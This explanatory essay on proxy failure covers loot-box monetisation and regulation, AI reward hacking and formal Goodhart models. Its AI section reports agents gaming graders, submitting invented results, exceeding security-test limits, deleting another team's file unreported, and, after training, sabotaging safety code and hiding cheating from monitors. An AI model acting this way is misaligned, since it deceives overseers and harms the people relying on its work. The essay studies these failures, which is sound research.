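The Call of Duty results suggest that in a team shooter, fairness helps keep most people playing. They don't refute the Electronic Arts proposal, because loosening the skill rules is different from matching players by their risk of quitting.

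### Loot boxes and the few who pay the most

Average revenue per user doesn't show who is paying. Suppose a free game has 1,000 players in a month, of whom 950 pay nothing, 45 pay $10 each and five pay $910 each. Revenue per user is $5, and 91 per cent of the money comes from five people. They may be wealthy enthusiasts or people who can't stop spending, and the metric is the same in either case.

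Loot boxes make very high spending easy. A loot box is a virtual container of random items, which players can often buy with real money or with in-game currency they have paid for. If a box costs $3 and has a 1 per cent chance of containing the outfit a player wants, the outfit costs $300 on average, and 37 per cent of players who open 100 boxes still won't have it. The Next Web's *Europe is coming for loot boxes, and the games industry is bracing* cites an estimate that chance-based purchases earned games companies about $23 billion in 2025.

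The British government's 2022 review of the evidence found an association between loot boxes and gambling-related harms but did not establish that one causes the other, according to *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026) by DCMS, the ministry responsible for the games industry.

A strong association between buying loot boxes and problem gambling doesn't show which causes the other. If a survey found that 6 per cent of loot-box buyers had a gambling problem, compared with 2 per cent of other players, at least three explanations would fit. Buying loot boxes may have taught some people to gamble, people who already had a gambling problem may have found loot boxes attractive, or impulsive people may be more likely to do both. Researchers could learn more by following non-gamblers for several years, or by having a studio set a low spending limit for a random group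 of players and comparing how much they and other players later gamble elsewhere.

Whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them matters a lot for predicting what a ban would achieve. But loot boxes could be harmful even if they don't cause gambling problems. If people with gambling problems are drawn to them, a studio that tunes its game for revenue per user will tend to find the offers on which those people spend most.

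### The cases against Epic Games and the publisher of Genshin Impact

Revenue also includes unintended purchases. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, of using confusing buttons that could charge players after a single press. The FTC found that the controller buttons for previewing and buying an item were swapped for some items in the shop. Players complained to Epic that they had bought things while trying to look at them, and one pointed out that the shop had no button to confirm a purchase.

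The FTC also alleged that until 2018, children could buy V-Bucks, Fortnite's currency, without any action by the cardholder. It said Epic's tactics led to hundreds of millions of dollars in unauthorised charges. In a complaint the FTC quoted, one parent wrote that a 10-year-old could easily buy almost $500 worth of coins. The agency also alleged that Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed such charges with their card companies.

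In 2023, the FTC finalised a settlement that required Epic to pay $245 million for refunds and get players' clear consent before charging them. The settlement also barred Epic from locking players out for disputing a charge. Epic separately agreed to pay a $275 million penalty over children's privacy. By December 2024, the FTC was sending out more than $72 million in refunds.

Epic denied that it had meant to mislead anyone. Game Developer quotes its statement that "No developer creates a game with the intention of ending up here", and reports that Epic urged other studios to make their payment screens as clear as possible. A studio could end up with a confusing shop without bad intentions, because such a shop could easily outperform a clear one in an A/B test judged on revenue, much as the Bing bug outperformed working search results. Besides the revenue data, Epic had the complaints, which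 described the problem accurately.

The FTC alleged that Cognosphere, which trades as HoYoverse and publishes the free role-playing game Genshin Impact, had deceived players about what loot box prizes really cost and how likely they were to win rare ones. In January 2025, the company agreed to pay $20 million and to block purchases by children under 16 without a parent's consent, according to the FTC's *Genshin Impact Game Developer Will be Banned from Selling Lootboxes to Teens*.

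Under further terms listed in XboxEra's *Developer Cognosphere Banned from Selling Loot Boxes to Teens Under 16* (2025), the company may sell loot boxes for virtual currency only if it also lets people buy them directly with real money, and it may not misstate the odds or prices. Video Games Chronicle's *Genshin Impact maker fined $20m over ‘deceptive’ loot boxes* reports that Cognosphere called many of the allegations "inaccurate" and said the game was designed for older teenagers and adults.

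Both companies settled, so the allegations are the regulator's case and not a court's verdict.

### New rules in 2026

Regulators have since moved from punishing deception towards restricting the designs themselves. In June 2026 PEGI, the European age-rating body, began giving games with paid random items a rating of 16 or higher. Petrov (2026) reports in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* that this raised the football game EA Sports FC's age rating from 3 to 16. Brazil is banning the sale of loot boxes to minors.

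On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that it would ban paid loot boxes for under-18s, along with purchases that help them win or progress. Games would have to disclose the odds to everyone and let any player switch loot boxes off. They would have to show virtual-currency prices in real money as well. Petrov explains that studios could not use bulk discounts to make these prices look lower.

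The proposal covers retention as well as revenue. Adults could turn off features designed to encourage compulsive play, such as streaks and notifications they did not trigger. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree on a final text, and companies would then probably have a year to prepare. In the largest cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

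Two trade bodies called the plan "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" and warned that it would be "game over" for the European industry, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026). They read the draft as treating any game rated below 18 as aimed at children. Petrov notes that loot boxes now push a game's rating up to 16, which would put it in the group where the act bans them. A publisher that wanted to keep selling them would in practice need an 18 rating. The consumer group BEUC welcomed the act as a way to give people back control over their time and money.

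Britain is still relying on the industry to act. On 4 December 2026, DCMS published a survey of more than 2,300 parents and nearly 2,500 children. Of the children, 45 per cent had spent money on loot boxes, and a third of the parents lacked even a basic understanding of them. Ukie, the British trade body, agreed to lead work on a four-point plan covering age checks, awareness of risks, clearer information, and monitoring. Tupikova (2026) reports in *UK Loot Box Plan* that the plan is due in late January 2027 and that the government will consider legislation if progress is too slow.

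### When people come back because they enjoy the game

Retention is good evidence of enjoyment when players lose nothing by leaving. Someone who is bored with a free game can delete it and try another, so if they return, they probably expect to have fun. Activision's surveys of Call of Duty players support this. Players tended to report less fun when they quit more matches or played fewer hours, and one-sided matches were also associated with less fun.

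However, Activision admits that it has "no direct measure for 'fun'", and its report gives no survey scores for the two halves of the 2024 test. The link between playing time and fun could also weaken if playing time became a target.

Retention is weaker evidence that players enjoy a game once the studio penalises them for staying away. A player with a 29-day streak may open the game for one minute, collect the reward and close it. That visit counts as much towards daily active users as an evening spent playing with friends. Other players continue because they don't want to waste what they have already put in (sunk cost). Someone who paid $10 for a season's worth of rewards and has unlocked most of them may play through weeks of boredom to get the rest. People can also keep coming back out of habit, opening the game on the bus each morning without really deciding to.

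In the Electronic Arts simulation, anyone who went eight hours without playing counted as having quit, so a contented player who went to bed was counted the same as one who left in disgust. The one-week measure avoids this problem but takes longer to collect.

An A/B test could separate enjoyment from the effect of a streak. If players without the streak log in less often but enjoy the game just as much, the streak was increasing visits but not enjoyment. Comparing players who turn streaks off, as the EU proposal would allow, with those who leave them on would be less informative, because the two groups probably differ in other ways.

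### Surveys, spending limits and limits on rewards

Asking players is the most direct alternative. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier matchmaker, designed for the shooter Ghost Recon Online, that learned to predict enjoyment from players' answers after each match. They objected that nobody had shown with real data that the system could collect enough answers.

Surveys can also mislead if they reach only the people who are still playing. Suppose 60 players rate a game 8 out of 10 and 40 rate it 3, for an average of 6. If an update drives away 20 of the unhappy players and changes nobody's opinion, the average rises to 6.75. So a studio has to survey the people who left too, or track retention alongside survey scores.

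Spending limits curb the heaviest losses, whatever their cause. Ukie's chief executive points to the limits and parental controls already available on every major platform. These help families who know about them, but many of the parents in the DCMS survey didn't know what they were guarding against. A limit that applied to everyone would protect more people but cost the studio much more. In the example of the 1,000 players, a cap of $100 a month would cut revenue from $5,000 to $950. A studio judged on revenue per user is unlikely to choose such a cap.

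Studios can also limit how much play they reward. World of Warcraft's rest bonus, which runs out as people play, is a mild limit. A stricter one might reward only the first three quests each day. This removes a reason to play all night but gives players a reason to log in every day, because they can't make up for a missed day later. A daily cap could therefore shorten sessions and raise daily active users even if players weren't having more fun.

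## AI agents that raise the score without doing the task

An AI program that learns a game purely from its score gets no other information about what its designers want. In 2016, OpenAI trained such a program on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that these points would reflect progress in the race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

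The program learned by reinforcement learning, trying different actions and becoming more likely to repeat those that led to more points. Suppose a complete race earns 1,000 points in two minutes, and circling in the lagoon earns 10 points a second. Two minutes of circling would earn 1,200 points, so training would favour circling over racing.

This is a simple case of reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists other early examples, such as a simulated claw that hovered in front of a ball so that a human observer thought it had grabbed the ball. Those programs found their tricks by trial and error. Today's agents use language models, which can read instructions, search files and run code, so they can also find a flaw in the scoring by looking for one.

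Reinforcement learning can exaggerate a quirk that has nothing to do with cheating. In April 2026, OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to Rogero, the company had trained a model with an automatic scorer meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, but it also gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then used some of that model's answers to train new models, which strengthened the habit.

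### GPU code that only appeared faster

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote faster code for GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. A language model proposed many versions of a piece of code, and the system checked that each gave the right answer, timed it, and built on the fastest. Sakana reported that the resulting code often ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard software.

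Outside programmers soon tested some of the code. One piece that Sakana had listed as about 150 times faster was about three times slower. The system had found a flaw in the checking program that let some code pass without doing the calculation. Sakana apologised, tightened its checks and said it would revise its paper and results.

In a search like this, a few versions that exploit a flaw can account for all the best results. Suppose a system tries 10,000 versions, of which 9,990 are legitimate and run at most three times as fast as the original. The other ten exploit a flaw in the checker and appear to run 100 times as fast. They make up only one in a thousand versions but take all of the top ten places. An extraordinary speed-up is therefore a reason to test the checker, much as Bing's engineers investigated a sudden jump in revenue before treating it as a success.

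Some code-optimisation benchmarks now include a second check. The post *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes one for GSO, which tests how well agents speed up existing software. After a change passes the tests for correctness and speed, a language model compares it several times with an expert's solution, and the majority verdict decides whether the change counts as a real improvement.

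### Benchmarks that measure cheating

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark for measuring how often coding agents cheat. The researchers gave agents programming problems in a setting where they could easily cheat by writing the expected answers to the visible tests directly into their programs or by editing the test file. They looked for cheating by running hidden tests, checking whether the test file had changed, and asking a language model to judge the work.

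Gabor and colleagues saw explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and some form of misbehaviour by these two and Google's Gemini CLI. Their judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of reward hacking, and adding the hidden tests helped very little. An honest program with a bug also fails hidden tests, so a failure doesn't prove that the agent cheated.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer jobs, such as searching server logs, processing data and speeding up code. Every job could be done honestly, and the instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring.

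In one task, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for entries that met certain conditions. Doing this honestly took about eight steps. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model looked through the folder, found a file of answers meant for the grader, and copied them in two steps. The answers were correct, so the run would have earned full marks on a benchmark that measured only correctness.

In another task, the agent had to prepare data, train a small model on it and report the model's accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and saw that it did not test the trained model. The agent then submitted invented accuracy figures and an empty file in place of the model. In its written reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Thaman found explicit justifications like this in 72 per cent of reward-hacking cases.

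The share of attempts in which a model used an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3's later training relied mainly on worked examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 used an exploit in 0.6 per cent of attempts, and did so less often than DeepSeek-R1-Zero in all four families of tasks.

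Each model attempted 180 tasks, 40 of them separately and 140 in 35 chains of one to seven tasks. If the percentages cover all 180, DeepSeek-V3 used an exploit once and DeepSeek-R1-Zero 25 times, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This is good evidence that the later training matters, but it does not prove that reinforcement learning was the cause because, as Thaman points out, the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

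This kind of failure doesn't require reinforcement learning either. Rogero cites a program trained on labelled X-rays to detect pneumonia. It partly learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and did much worse on scans from elsewhere.

Thaman also tested environments with fewer shortcuts. The o3 agent, for example, solved the log task without cheating when it could not reach the grader's files. Across the benchmark, such changes cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7 per cent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. The agents completed as many tasks as before, so they had mostly been taking shortcuts on work they could do.

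Agents may use exploits more often on harder tasks. Thaman found that models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. In chains of five tasks, the average exploit rate was 8.1 per cent for the main tasks but 2.3 per cent for small, simple ones, such as checking dates.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Most of the models in Thaman's study are now old. More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark tests 20 models on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Each model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results from the tracker.

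| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Newer models from the same company tend to cheat less. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, compared with 14.1 for Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0 and 19.5 per cent, all far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to be due to error.

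An average cheating rate of 4 per cent could mean that a model cheats occasionally in many scenarios, or that it cheats every time in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others. A company choosing an agent would want to know which, since the one bad scenario might resemble its own work.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model called Beam stayed within the permitted limits of a security exercise in all five runs when it could solve the exercise that way. When the exercise was impossible within those limits, Beam broke them in four runs out of five. In another scenario, Beam could finish its task only by overwriting a shared store of software packages, and it did so in three runs out of five. Five runs are too few for a precise rate, but the contrast suggests that Beam cheated mainly when it had no legitimate way to finish.

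Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, according to Faisal.

### Clearing space in a shared build cache

One of the tracker's scenarios closely resembles the database tuning described earlier. A build cache stores finished parts of programs so that programmers can fetch them instead of rebuilding them. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a cache shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

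The proxy here is free space. Deleting one 9,100-megabyte file frees as much as deleting 910 old files of 10 megabytes each, with far less work. An agent judged only on free space has no reason to check who is using the file, or to keep looking for files that nobody needs.

Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, this agent did what it was literally told to do. As with the database tuners, the harm was to a secondary objective, here the other team's work. That team would at least have to rebuild the file, assuming it still had what it needed. Without a report, the team might first spend hours finding out why its software had stopped building.

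Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking because its definition is fairly broad. According to Faisal, the definition includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. A person could make the same mistake, especially if nobody had said that other teams' files were off limits. A constraint would be the obvious protection, as it was for OtterTune. For example, the cache could block the deletion of any file that somebody had used in the past week.

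### Cheating on security tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that every model it tested for cheating had cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which agents must find a hidden code by breaking into a simulated computer system. They are allowed to break in, but only within set limits. AISI counts an agent as cheating if it takes a shortcut outside the task's scope or one the rules forbid. A language model searched the agents' records for such attempts.

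Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives cheating rates for five models, each with 475 runs: 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. With that many runs, chance could move each figure by two or three percentage points, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and thinks training methods matter a lot. Rogero reports that other benchmarks give conflicting results on this link.

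These rates are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 per cent of AISI's runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent of Gray Swan's, but AISI's tasks involved breaking into computers, which may lead to more rule-breaking than the ordinary office work in Gray Swan's. Gray Swan's results for successive models are better evidence of improvement.

AISI's most serious case began with a setup error that made one task impossible to solve. The agent kept looking for another way to get the code, and eventually tried to reach AISI's own systems from a service on the open internet. This set off a security alert but did no damage. As with Beam, the worst behaviour came when the agent could not succeed honestly.

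Cheating can also make a model look much more capable than it is. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security challenges. On average, the models passed 41.5 per cent but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. For some models, the pass rate was up to five times the rate of honest solutions.

The strictest instructions against cheating listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the average cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, though four models cheated more than before. The models also changed how they cheated, searching the web for answers less often and examining the testing system more. The instructions therefore moved some of the cheating to the testing system, where it could do more damage.

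Cheating can spoil a test without harming anyone. In June 2026, the software company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix known software bugs. Rogero reports that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved a published solution instead of working one out. A programmer who needed a bug fixed might be happy with that, but anyone who used the score to predict how well the agent would handle a new bug would overestimate its ability.

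### Whether cheating leads to other misbehaviour

Researchers at Anthropic found that learning to cheat on coding tests can affect a model's behaviour well beyond those tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those methods worked.

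Once the model cheated successfully in more than 2 per cent of attempts, it also began to do worse on six tests of other misbehaviour. Rogero lists deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research among the results. In one test, the model tried to weaken code for safety research in 12 per cent of attempts. Further training on people's ratings improved its behaviour in casual conversation, but not in more complex tasks.

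In another training run on the same tasks, the researchers penalised cheating, and the other misbehaviour did not increase. Reading the documents did not increase it either. Learning to cheat successfully therefore seems to have caused the increase. The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the result shows what can happen in training but not how often it does.

The post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a similar effect. Models trained on fairly harmless examples of reward hacking also cheated when doing so required causing serious harm and avoiding oversight. The researchers call this "some evidence" and note that the models may have behaved differently because they recognised that they were being tested.

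In *Measuring Reward-Seeking* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether training makes a model more likely to follow its grader's preferences over those of its users or developers. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that did not include safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. For example, a model might learn that users want short answers but that the grader gives higher marks to long ones. If it then writes long answers, it is following the grader.

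Later unreleased versions of o3 sided with the grader more often. This is more worrying than a set of specific tricks, because a model that optimises for whatever its grader rewards can do so in situations that weren't in its training. But o3 came out in 2025, and the released version had safety training that these versions lacked.

Training on many different tasks might encourage this tendency because it favours habits that work on all of them. Suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts on one task. A trick that works only on that task could earn a reward up to 10,000 times. If the attempts are instead spread evenly over 1,000 tasks, the same trick could earn a reward at most ten times, but a general habit of working out what the grader rewards could still earn one on all 10,000 attempts.

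Varied training normally helps stop a program from relying on the quirks of one task, so it would be awkward for developers if it also taught programs to cheat. But it need not have that effect, because reading the instructions carefully and doing the work properly are also general strategies, and they would earn rewards on every task if the graders were hard to fool.

Cheating can also spread between agents that are already in use. In Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents shared a record of their teammates' work. The 17 experiments involved six models and 20,111 agents. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated.

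An agent can infer something about what its employer will tolerate from an accepted cheat, so some copying is expected. However, most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. In a version where an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents cheated, close to the 33 per cent who cheated with an empty record. The agents in that version may therefore not have been copying, although the conditions may have differed.

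The habit also carried over when Vaid gave agents a different problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, but only 2 per cent of the others. A company that tests its agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how much they would cheat as a team.

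### Why low rates of cheating are hard to interpret

Gray Swan's results suggest that some developers have greatly reduced the kinds of cheating its tests can detect, but other cheating may go undetected. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. Asking the agents does not solve this, because they did not reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

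Rogero notes that if developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may keep cheating but stop mentioning it. The reasoning, a proxy for whether the model cheats, has then become a target, and developers could easily mistake fewer admissions of cheating for less cheating.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks so that a program, rather than a human inspector or language-model judge, can detect whether an agent has used one. This makes the count of such cases more reliable, but the program could still miss an agent that finds a shortcut nobody planted.

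A low cheating rate may also mean that the test gave agents little reason to cheat. *principled interpretability of reward hacking* describes games of noughts and crosses and chess in which agents tried to earn as many points as possible. An agent could cheat or give up some of its points for a hint. The most capable models cheated more often as the researchers increased the number of points a hint required. If an agent never cheats when a hint requires one point but often does when it requires fifty, a test that only used one-point hints would find no cheating. Thaman's harder tasks and Beam's impossible exercise also suggest that the cheating rate depends on how much reason a test gives agents to cheat.

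Gray Swan's score could itself become a target now that Gray Swan publicly ranks companies by it. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder to train a model on them. Developers could still concentrate on preventing the kinds of cheating that the benchmark covers and neglect others. They could do this in good faith, as the V8 team did when it tuned its engine to Octane.

People may also check real work less closely than tests. The research organisation Transluce examined records of people's coding sessions with AI agents. According to Rogero, it found that agents often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and that nearly 2 per cent of the sessions included a flagrant or highly consequential case.

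The total harm also depends on how many tasks agents do and how much damage each cheat causes. If a company cuts its agents' cheating rate from 10 to 1 per cent but gives them 100 times as many tasks, the number of cheats will rise tenfold. AISI adds that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are more damaging and harder to detect, so the harm could grow even if the cheating rate stays the same. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how a test was grading them, according to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026).

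## What the cases have in common: models of when a proxy fails

In each of the eight cases, optimisation raised the proxy, or would have if people had allowed it. The effect on the goal varied much more.

| Case | Proxy | Goal | What was lost | Who or what optimised | Kind of failure | What happened to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA | Copying speed | RNA that still makes viruses | Virus-making genes | Selection in test tubes | Extremal | Fell |
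| Databases | Speed in tests | Speed without data loss | Protection against power cuts | Tuning programs | Extremal | Would fall without forbidden settings |
| Browsers and compilers | Benchmark score | Speed of ordinary programs | Speed of some applications | Engineers | Extremal, sometimes adversarial | Rose, stalled, fell in places |
| Leaderboards | Test score | Ability on new material | Accuracy of the scores | Researchers and companies | Regressional | Kept rising |
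| Search | Queries and revenue | Users who find what they want | Relevant results | A bug that A/B tests might have kept | Causal | Fell |
| Players | Points and equipment | Enjoyment | Variety and challenge | The players | Extremal | Fell for some players |
| Live games | Return visits and spending | Enjoyment and willing payment | Consent to some purchases | Studios | Causal, sometimes adversarial | Mostly unmeasured |
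| AI agents | Score from a grader | The task done as intended | The work, or other people's files | Training, and the agents | Extremal or adversarial | Not achieved when agents cheated |

The first row is written from the position of someone who wanted infectious RNA, though the biologists did not. The kinds of failure come from Manheim and Garrabrant, and several of the labels are debatable. Database tuning fits these categories worst, because the speed test would still measure speed accurately even as the database lost its protection.

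### Taking effort from what nobody measures

Suppose a team divides ten units of effort between a database's speed, which it measures, and the safety of the data, which it doesn't. The database's value is the square root of speed times safety, so a fast database that loses all its data has no value.

| Speed (the proxy) | Safety | Value (the goal) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
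| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The proxy, speed, rises from 2 to 10, while the goal rises from 4 to 5 and then falls to 0. Anyone who compared only the first two rows would conclude that speed was a good proxy, because the database had been too slow and extra speed did help. Most of the decline comes from the last two increases in speed. Raising speed from 8 to 9 lowers the goal from 4 to 3, and raising it to 10 lowers the goal to 0.

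The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem for employers and workers in 1991. An employer who can't see everything a worker does may pay a bonus for the results that are easy to measure. If measured and unmeasured tasks compete for the worker's time, a bigger bonus draws effort away from the unmeasured ones, so a fixed wage can work better. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes this problem as closely related to the design of reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour.

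Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a more general result about a robot whose owner values several things but has put only some of them into its objective. They assume that the owner always wants more of each thing and that increasing any of them uses up a shared resource. If the robot maximises its objective and the world settles into a final state, everything left out of the objective ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resource to increase something in the objective.

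The owner may not mind. If the database's value were speed plus safety, every way of dividing the ten units would be worth 10. A second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the owner's utility must eventually fall below any chosen level:

- For any level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad.
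- At least one thing outside the objective can fall far enough.

Diminishing returns can satisfy the first condition if the utility each thing adds per unit of resource falls towards zero, the utilities and resource use of different things simply add up, and nothing comes to need almost no resources. The second condition limits where the theorem applies, because some harms are bounded. A database, for example, can lose no more than all its data.

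Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a content feed whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the feed starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the designers optimise only the first two. When all four amounts are 5, the total is 20. If optimisation continues until the first two are about 7.1 each and the others are zero, the total falls to 14.1, which is lower than at the start. In the researchers' own simulation, the total also rose and then fell below its starting value, whichever two of the four they optimised.

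### When a high score is partly luck

If the proxy equals the goal plus an unrelated error, and the goal and the error each follow a standard bell curve, the expected goal is half the proxy. A candidate that scores 2 is worth 1 on average, and one that scores 4 is worth 2. This failure, called regressional, is mild because a candidate with a higher score is still better on average.

The half comes from the variances. For bell curves, the share of a high score that reflects the goal is

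variance of the goal ÷ (variance of the goal + variance of the error).

If the error's standard deviation is three times the goal's, the share is a tenth. If every candidate is equally good, as with the 27 equal chatbot variants, the share is zero and the winner's lead is all luck. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that if this kind of noise were the only problem, the goal would always rise with the proxy, so a fall in the goal must have another cause.

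### A few enormous errors

Extreme values are very rare in a bell curve, so if two people's heights add up to four metres, both are probably about two metres tall. Wealth is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If two people's fortunes add up to a billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it.

Suppose a search produces a million candidates whose true quality follows a standard bell curve with an average of zero. The score is correct for 999 in every thousand. For the rest, a scoring flaw adds between 100 and 10,000 points, regardless of quality.

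| Candidates selected | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| All | 0.0 |
| Top 10% | 1.7 |
| Top 1% | 2.4 |
| Top 0.2% | 1.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.0 |

Modest selection works well because few of the selected scores are flawed. By the top 0.1 per cent, only flawed scores remain. Selecting harder still would pick the biggest flaws, so average quality would stay near zero.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, optimising the proxy can return the goal to its starting average. The proof requires that the error be independent of the goal, that the goal have a finite average, and that very large errors be much more common than equally large values of the goal. It also assumes that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them almost always accounts for it. If the errors are independent of the goal but extreme ones become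 rare fast enough, and the goal has no upper limit, optimising the proxy instead raises the goal without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached a similar result for a goal whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When errors follow an exponential curve, the average goal value rises to a plateau as selection tightens, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. When errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, the average rises, drops sharply and ends where it was before any selection. They call this a strong Goodhart's law because, among the top candidates, a higher score goes with a lower goal value. A worse candidate needs a bigger error to reach a given score, but under a power law, errors that pass a higher bar tend to exceed it by more.

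They also estimate how selective one can be before power-law errors do harm. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, the limit is choosing the top-scoring half of candidates, or slightly fewer. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent, and choosing the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These rough figures assume a goal with a fixed maximum. With independent bell-curve errors, there is no such limit.

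A heavy tail in the distribution of the goal can help. If a few songs are a thousand times as popular as the rest, a record company will still find the hits even if its predictions are moderately wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that when both goal and error follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates approaches 1.

### Errors that depend on the goal

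The assumption that errors are independent of quality is often false. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre candidates' scores contain errors. The highest scores then go to mediocre candidates with errors in their favour, and harder selection stops improving quality.

Dependence between the goal and the proxy's error need not be harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied a goal and an error that together follow a two-dimensional bell curve. If the goal varies more than the error, it keeps rising with the proxy, however the goal and error are related. The correlation between goal and proxy still shrinks towards zero among top scorers, which would make the proxy seem to have failed to anyone watching only that correlation. They call this a benign Goodhart's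 law.

In the harmful example, the goal averages 1 and can't go below zero, and large errors tend to occur when the goal is low. Among candidates that score above 100, the average goal is about 0.0001 with one distribution of errors and about 0.000001 with another in which extreme errors are rarer. Rarer extreme errors make the outcome worse here because a huge error is then stronger evidence that the goal is very low.

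El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the goal can even fall without limit if the worst options are the most prone to extreme errors. The errors can still average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal. Sakana's search for faster GPU code had a similar weakness, because code that skipped the calculation could appear to run at almost any speed.

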